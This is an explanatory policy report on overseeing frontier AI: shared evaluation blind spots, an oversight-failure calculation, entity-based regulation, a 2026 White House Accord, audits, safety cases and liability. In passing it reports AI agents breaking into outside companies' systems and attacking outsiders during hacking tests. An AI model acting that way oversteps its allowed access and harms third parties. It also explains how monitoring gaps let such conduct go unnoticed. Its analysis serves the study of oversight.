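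### Models that nobody can monitor

Almost none of this works for a model whose weights are public. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its systems, the model's developer could not see what the model was doing. That use was legitimate, but the developer could not have seen a criminal's use either. It can count downloads, but one download may serve a single student or a company with a million customers. It can't suspend an account, and if a version turns out to flatter people in distress, it can only publish a better one and hope users switch. Other people also retrain open models and share the results, so the harmful version may be one the original developer never made.

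Narayanan and Kapoor suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This would cover the cloud companies and websites through which many people use open models, without requiring developers to track the model files they release. It would miss anyone who runs a model privately, including most people with a serious reason to hide.

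For those users, the evidence has to come from where the harm occurs. Email providers can count phishing messages, banks can count frauds, and hospitals can ask patients in crisis whether they had been talking to a chatbot. Surveys like UK AISI's also cover open models, because the researchers ask people about their habits instead of asking companies for logs. They have to repeat the survey regularly to see a trend, and a respondent who relies on a chatbot may not know which model it uses.

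## What follows when every overseer relies on the same check?

Developers, government institutes and the EU's AI Office mostly look for the same few dangerous capabilities, at about the same time, and usually in models that the developer has agreed to share. This saves a lot of effort if they are right about where the danger lies, but if one is wrong, the others probably are too. Few checks on frontier AI are as independent as doctors asking patients in crisis about chatbots. These doctors don't depend on developers' tests, so they can notice a harm that those tests missed.

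### What a shared check is good for

A common method lets testers compare results and divide the work. The British and American institutes could test o1 together in 2024 because they were looking for much the same things. When AISI found that tests with small token budgets understate hacking ability, every team running similar tests learned that its own scores might be too low.

Sharing also saves money and expert time. A developer that sells in Europe, California and New York can run one set of biology tests and describe the results to each government. Several groups are working separately on better ways to manage frontier AI risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that without more coordination, these groups could start from flawed assumptions about the state of the field, duplicate each other's work and leave companies unsure which practice applies where.

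Lawmakers also need a common vocabulary, which so far they only partly have. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, industry and government mostly agree that the law should recognise a separate category for the most advanced systems. But the 2023 American executive order used the term "dual-use foundation models", while the EU uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the two terms are not synonymous.

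*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, lists questions that lawmakers have to answer before measuring the computation that went into a model. These include whether to count the computation that produced artificial training data, and whether to count the repeated part twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Two states could answer differently, and the same model would then fall under the law in one but not the other.

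### Three reviewers with one blind spot

Suppose three reviewers examine a dangerous model, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's errors come from a cause that affects all three, such as a threat that nobody thought to test for. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami knocked out all but one of the backup generators that were running, so having a dozen of them gave little protection. A simple formula that reliability engineers use for such cases gives the chance that all n reviewers fail:

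βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that one reviewer misses the danger, and β (beta) is the share of that chance that comes from the common cause. The first term, βp, is the chance that the common cause occurs, in which case everybody misses the danger. The second term is the chance that all the reviewers miss it for their own separate reasons. With p = 0.2, β = 0.5 and three reviewers, the result is 0.1 + 0.1³, or about 10 percent. (Adding the terms double-counts the rare cases in which both things happen, but this hardly changes the answer.)

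| Number of reviewers | Chance that all miss the danger, independent errors | Chance that all miss it, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

The first term doesn't depend on the number of reviewers, so adding more of the same kind can't bring the result below 10 percent. A fourth reviewer just like the others would reduce it from 10.1 percent to 10.01. A fourth who worked in a completely different way would reduce it to about 4 percent, even if that reviewer were twice as likely as the others to miss the danger (0.101 × 0.4).

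These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured β for AI oversight. A researcher could try to estimate it by collecting cases in which a danger was discovered late and counting how many overseers had missed it for the same reason, but few such cases are public so far. The calculation also overstates the protection the present system provides, because it assumes that one reviewer's alarm is enough to stop the model, while most of the government testers can only advise.

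Using varied reviewers can also produce more false alarms. If three independent reviewers each wrongly object to one safe model in ten, about 27 percent of safe models will receive at least one objection (1 − 0.9³). A regulator who wants different kinds of check has to decide how much weight to give a single objection.

### What the overseers take for granted

Most overseers watch for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and either automated AI research or loss of control. The lists are similar partly because they have a common origin. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted frameworks after Anthropic's, and legislators then built on those frameworks, so an omission can pass from one company's policy into a statute. The next laws may also start from company proposals. By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation,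 according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026).

Most overseers also treat release as the key moment, although the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant to be released.

Developers also control most of the access to their models. METR, the British institute and the American one may all receive the same early version of a model, with similar limits on the number of requests. If that version is unfinished or the connection is slow, they will all underestimate the model's capabilities, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Politics can also remove a tester, as the British institute found in September.

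Laws also depend on a guess about how AI improves. The EU and California identify the models they worry about partly by the computation used in training, which made sense while companies improved models mainly by training bigger ones. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this period seemed to be ending, with serious consequences for rules that assumed it would continue. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that reasoned at length before answering. It could beat many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly used too little training computation to have been covered by SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. The EU is less exposed to this mistake because the European Commission can designate models below its computing threshold.

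The tests themselves have already had something close to a common-cause failure. In 2026, models attacked outsiders during hacking exercises run by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. OpenAI had at least tried to keep its models off the internet, but none of the three seems to have expected a model to attack outsiders to finish an exercise. A fourth tester with similar practices would probably have made the same mistake.

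### Where one regime might catch another's errors

The regimes differ in what they cover. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, but those of its two main rivals do, and the American benchmark measures only hacking. If Anthropic became careless about hacking in practice, other overseers would still be checking for it.

Because the American benchmark is secret, its mistakes are also likely to differ from the developers' mistakes. But the secrecy makes the benchmark's mistakes harder to find, so Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would add outside assessors.

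A useful second check has to look for the same danger in a different way. China's assessment is the least like the others, but it would do little to reveal that a model could help make a virus. UK AISI's tests of how models behave come closer to this. They use different evidence from a capability test and can reveal a dangerous model that the developer expected its safeguards to contain. The European Commission's power to demand access could be even more valuable, because the Commission could order an evaluation without the developer's consent.

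People outside the regimes have caught some of the most important errors. Hugging Face discovered the break-in on its own systems and reported it before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing. METR looked at how Anthropic's researchers worked as well as benchmark scores, and found it plausible that the company had crossed a threshold Anthropic thought it hadn't.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer, rather than any particular model, the main target of regulation. In their sample wording, a law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and describe several alternatives. (Ball joined the White House science office after writing the paper.)

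The best argument for Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might guard a new training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for detecting sabotage. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, and testing each one alone could miss the risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable agent from which the developer has removed dangerous biological knowledge, working alongside a weaker model that still has it.

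Some compare AI with finance rather than with drugs. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products depend on how the bank behaves every day, and American law often regulates the bank as a whole. A chatbot seems more like a bank account, since its developer can change it overnight.

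A spending threshold would also remove a bad incentive. If a law applied only to models with certain dangerous properties, companies would have a reason not to look for those properties. A company over the spending threshold would have the same duties whatever it found.

The proposal has two large gaps. A spending threshold deliberately exempts small developers, some of which could become dangerous cheaply by copying or retraining an open model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept that to spare start-ups and focus a regulator's scarce expertise on the biggest firms. Their paper is about whom to regulate, so it also leaves open what the covered companies would have to do. If a regulator required only capability tests before release, it would recreate the shared check.

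The industry might write the duties itself. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how such a body could work. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, and a company could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture the body or its rules to stifle companies. Lawfare argues that careful design of its governance and its relationship with the agency can guard against both. Such a body would also put every developer under the same rules, so any mistake in them would affect all developers.

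### The White House Accord

American companies have already promised some company-level oversight. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration was under pressure because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other companies' systems. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies agreed to prevent their tools from hacking systems "in unintended ways" and to work with independent auditors who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight as the four layers of protection.

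The signed text had no dates. On December 3 the White House published a timetable that it had agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
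| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

This is a real step towards overseeing companies, since they would have to keep the promises whether or not a model reached a threshold or came up for release. The promises also cover Nvidia, whose own framework had no capability thresholds, but Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six.

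But a company could meet every December deadline with a few appointments and an announcement. The promises are voluntary, Stan notes, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The timetable partly answers this criticism, because reporters can check on January 1 whether each company has named an auditor, though they won't be able to tell whether the auditor is any good.

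### Independent audits

An auditor can examine things that no test of a model would reveal, such as who can copy the weights, whether staff act on alarms and whether the company follows its own policy. The best example so far is METR's discovery of the gap in OpenAI's monitoring. A tester with access only to the finished model could not have found that gap.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, identifies the main weakness of the Accord's audits. The signatories didn't define who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to examine only a narrow part of a company's safety work and then issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The evaluator may even have helped to design the controls it is assessing. Desai wants minimum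 qualifications, published methods and disclosure of commercial relationships. Her firm sells this kind of work and would gain from such rules, but the history of accounting supports her. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen more for consulting than for auditing. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

An auditor also needs a standard to compare the company with. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that all three leading developers have retreated from their own commitments or found ways around them. The first claim fits American law better than European law, because the EU requires developers to reduce systemic risk. In the United States, an auditor might truthfully report that a company had followed its safety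 policy even if the policy was inadequate.

There may not be enough auditors either. Anthropic has an outsider review its compliance with its main procedural commitments every year, but argues that broader outside review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations do it. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to hire such organisations would help create them. The Accord now creates six customers at once. If all six hire the same two or three firms, or firms that recruit from the developers, the auditors may share their clients' assumptions.

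### Risk reports and safety cases

A company can also assess its risks as a whole, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. The main benefit is that others can criticize the steps of a written argument. Reviewers at METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low and still show that the first report didn't justify it. Anthropic also shares the unredacted version with staff who have ordinary security clearance, so people who know the systems can object to claims that outsiders cannot check.

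Still, the company writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework".

A regulator could require a full safety case, as regulators of some dangerous industries do. The developer would then have to show that its model is safe, not just that nobody had proved it dangerous. That would help in the grey zone, where the evidence supports neither conclusion. It would also let the developer combine evidence about ability, behaviour, safeguards and monitoring, so that a failure in one wouldn't necessarily defeat the whole argument.

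Safety cases can also fail when the people involved share a mistaken assumption. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, a Ministry of Defence team had overseen the work, and QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had been flying for more than thirty years. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake about a new model because its earlier models had caused no disaster.

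### Liability and insurance

A court can make a company pay for a harm the court didn't foresee, so liability depends less than most oversight on the shared list of risks. A developer that expects to pay for any harm its models cause has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

Liability works less well for the largest harms. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, is worth $50 billion, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that its model will cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so society would gain from spending up to that amount to remove the risk. But Tarn can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. If it considered only its own losses, it would spend no more than that, which is a twentieth of what would be worth spending for society.

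Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it would want to inspect Tarn's security and could charge less if the protections were good. But insurers usually set prices from records of past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They also rely on claims being mostly unrelated. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that one successful attack on a widely used system could make countless systems across the economy fail. An insurer that covered many of the system's users would receive their claims together, so insurance has a common-cause problem too.

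*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes instead that private bodies, licensed by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. According to *Liability for misuse of models*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, the government would place few restrictions on how these bodies worked but would review their licences periodically. Ball intends the scheme to be transitional.

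Competing certifiers might use different methods, which would make their errors less alike. But because developers choose their certifier, certifiers might also compete to be the easiest to satisfy, so much would depend on the government's willingness to revoke a certifier's licence. Certified developers would also face less pressure from lawsuits. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, calls the proposal strong but sees limits to it if AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, or if governments begin to treat AI development as a matter of national security. Market incentives would matter less in either case.

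### Preparing society for a failure

Governments and companies can also prepare for the harm itself. Software companies can fix flaws faster, firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and health services can keep spare capacity. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, including a stolen one or an open one that nobody can recall. They also don't depend on anyone having tested the model correctly.

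Defenders can use capability tests to decide which work is urgent. Open models trail the leading closed ones by only months at hacking, so everyone else has roughly that long to prepare after an alarming result for a closed model. Anthropic used a similar interval when it gave Mythos Preview to the makers of critical software before attackers had comparable tools. This early warning could make a test worth running even if its result never delayed a release.

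Preparation costs money every year, however, and is easy to cut when nothing has gone wrong. Taxpayers, hospitals and small businesses would pay much of the bill while developers kept the revenue. Preparation also gives developers an excuse to release a risky model on the grounds that society ought to be ready for it. And if governments prepare only for the threats on the shared list, they will miss the same dangers as the testers.

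General preparations avoid some of that problem. A hospital that can work on paper for a week can survive a computer failure that nobody predicted. An engineered epidemic would be much harder to withstand, because many people could die before anyone had developed and distributed a vaccine.
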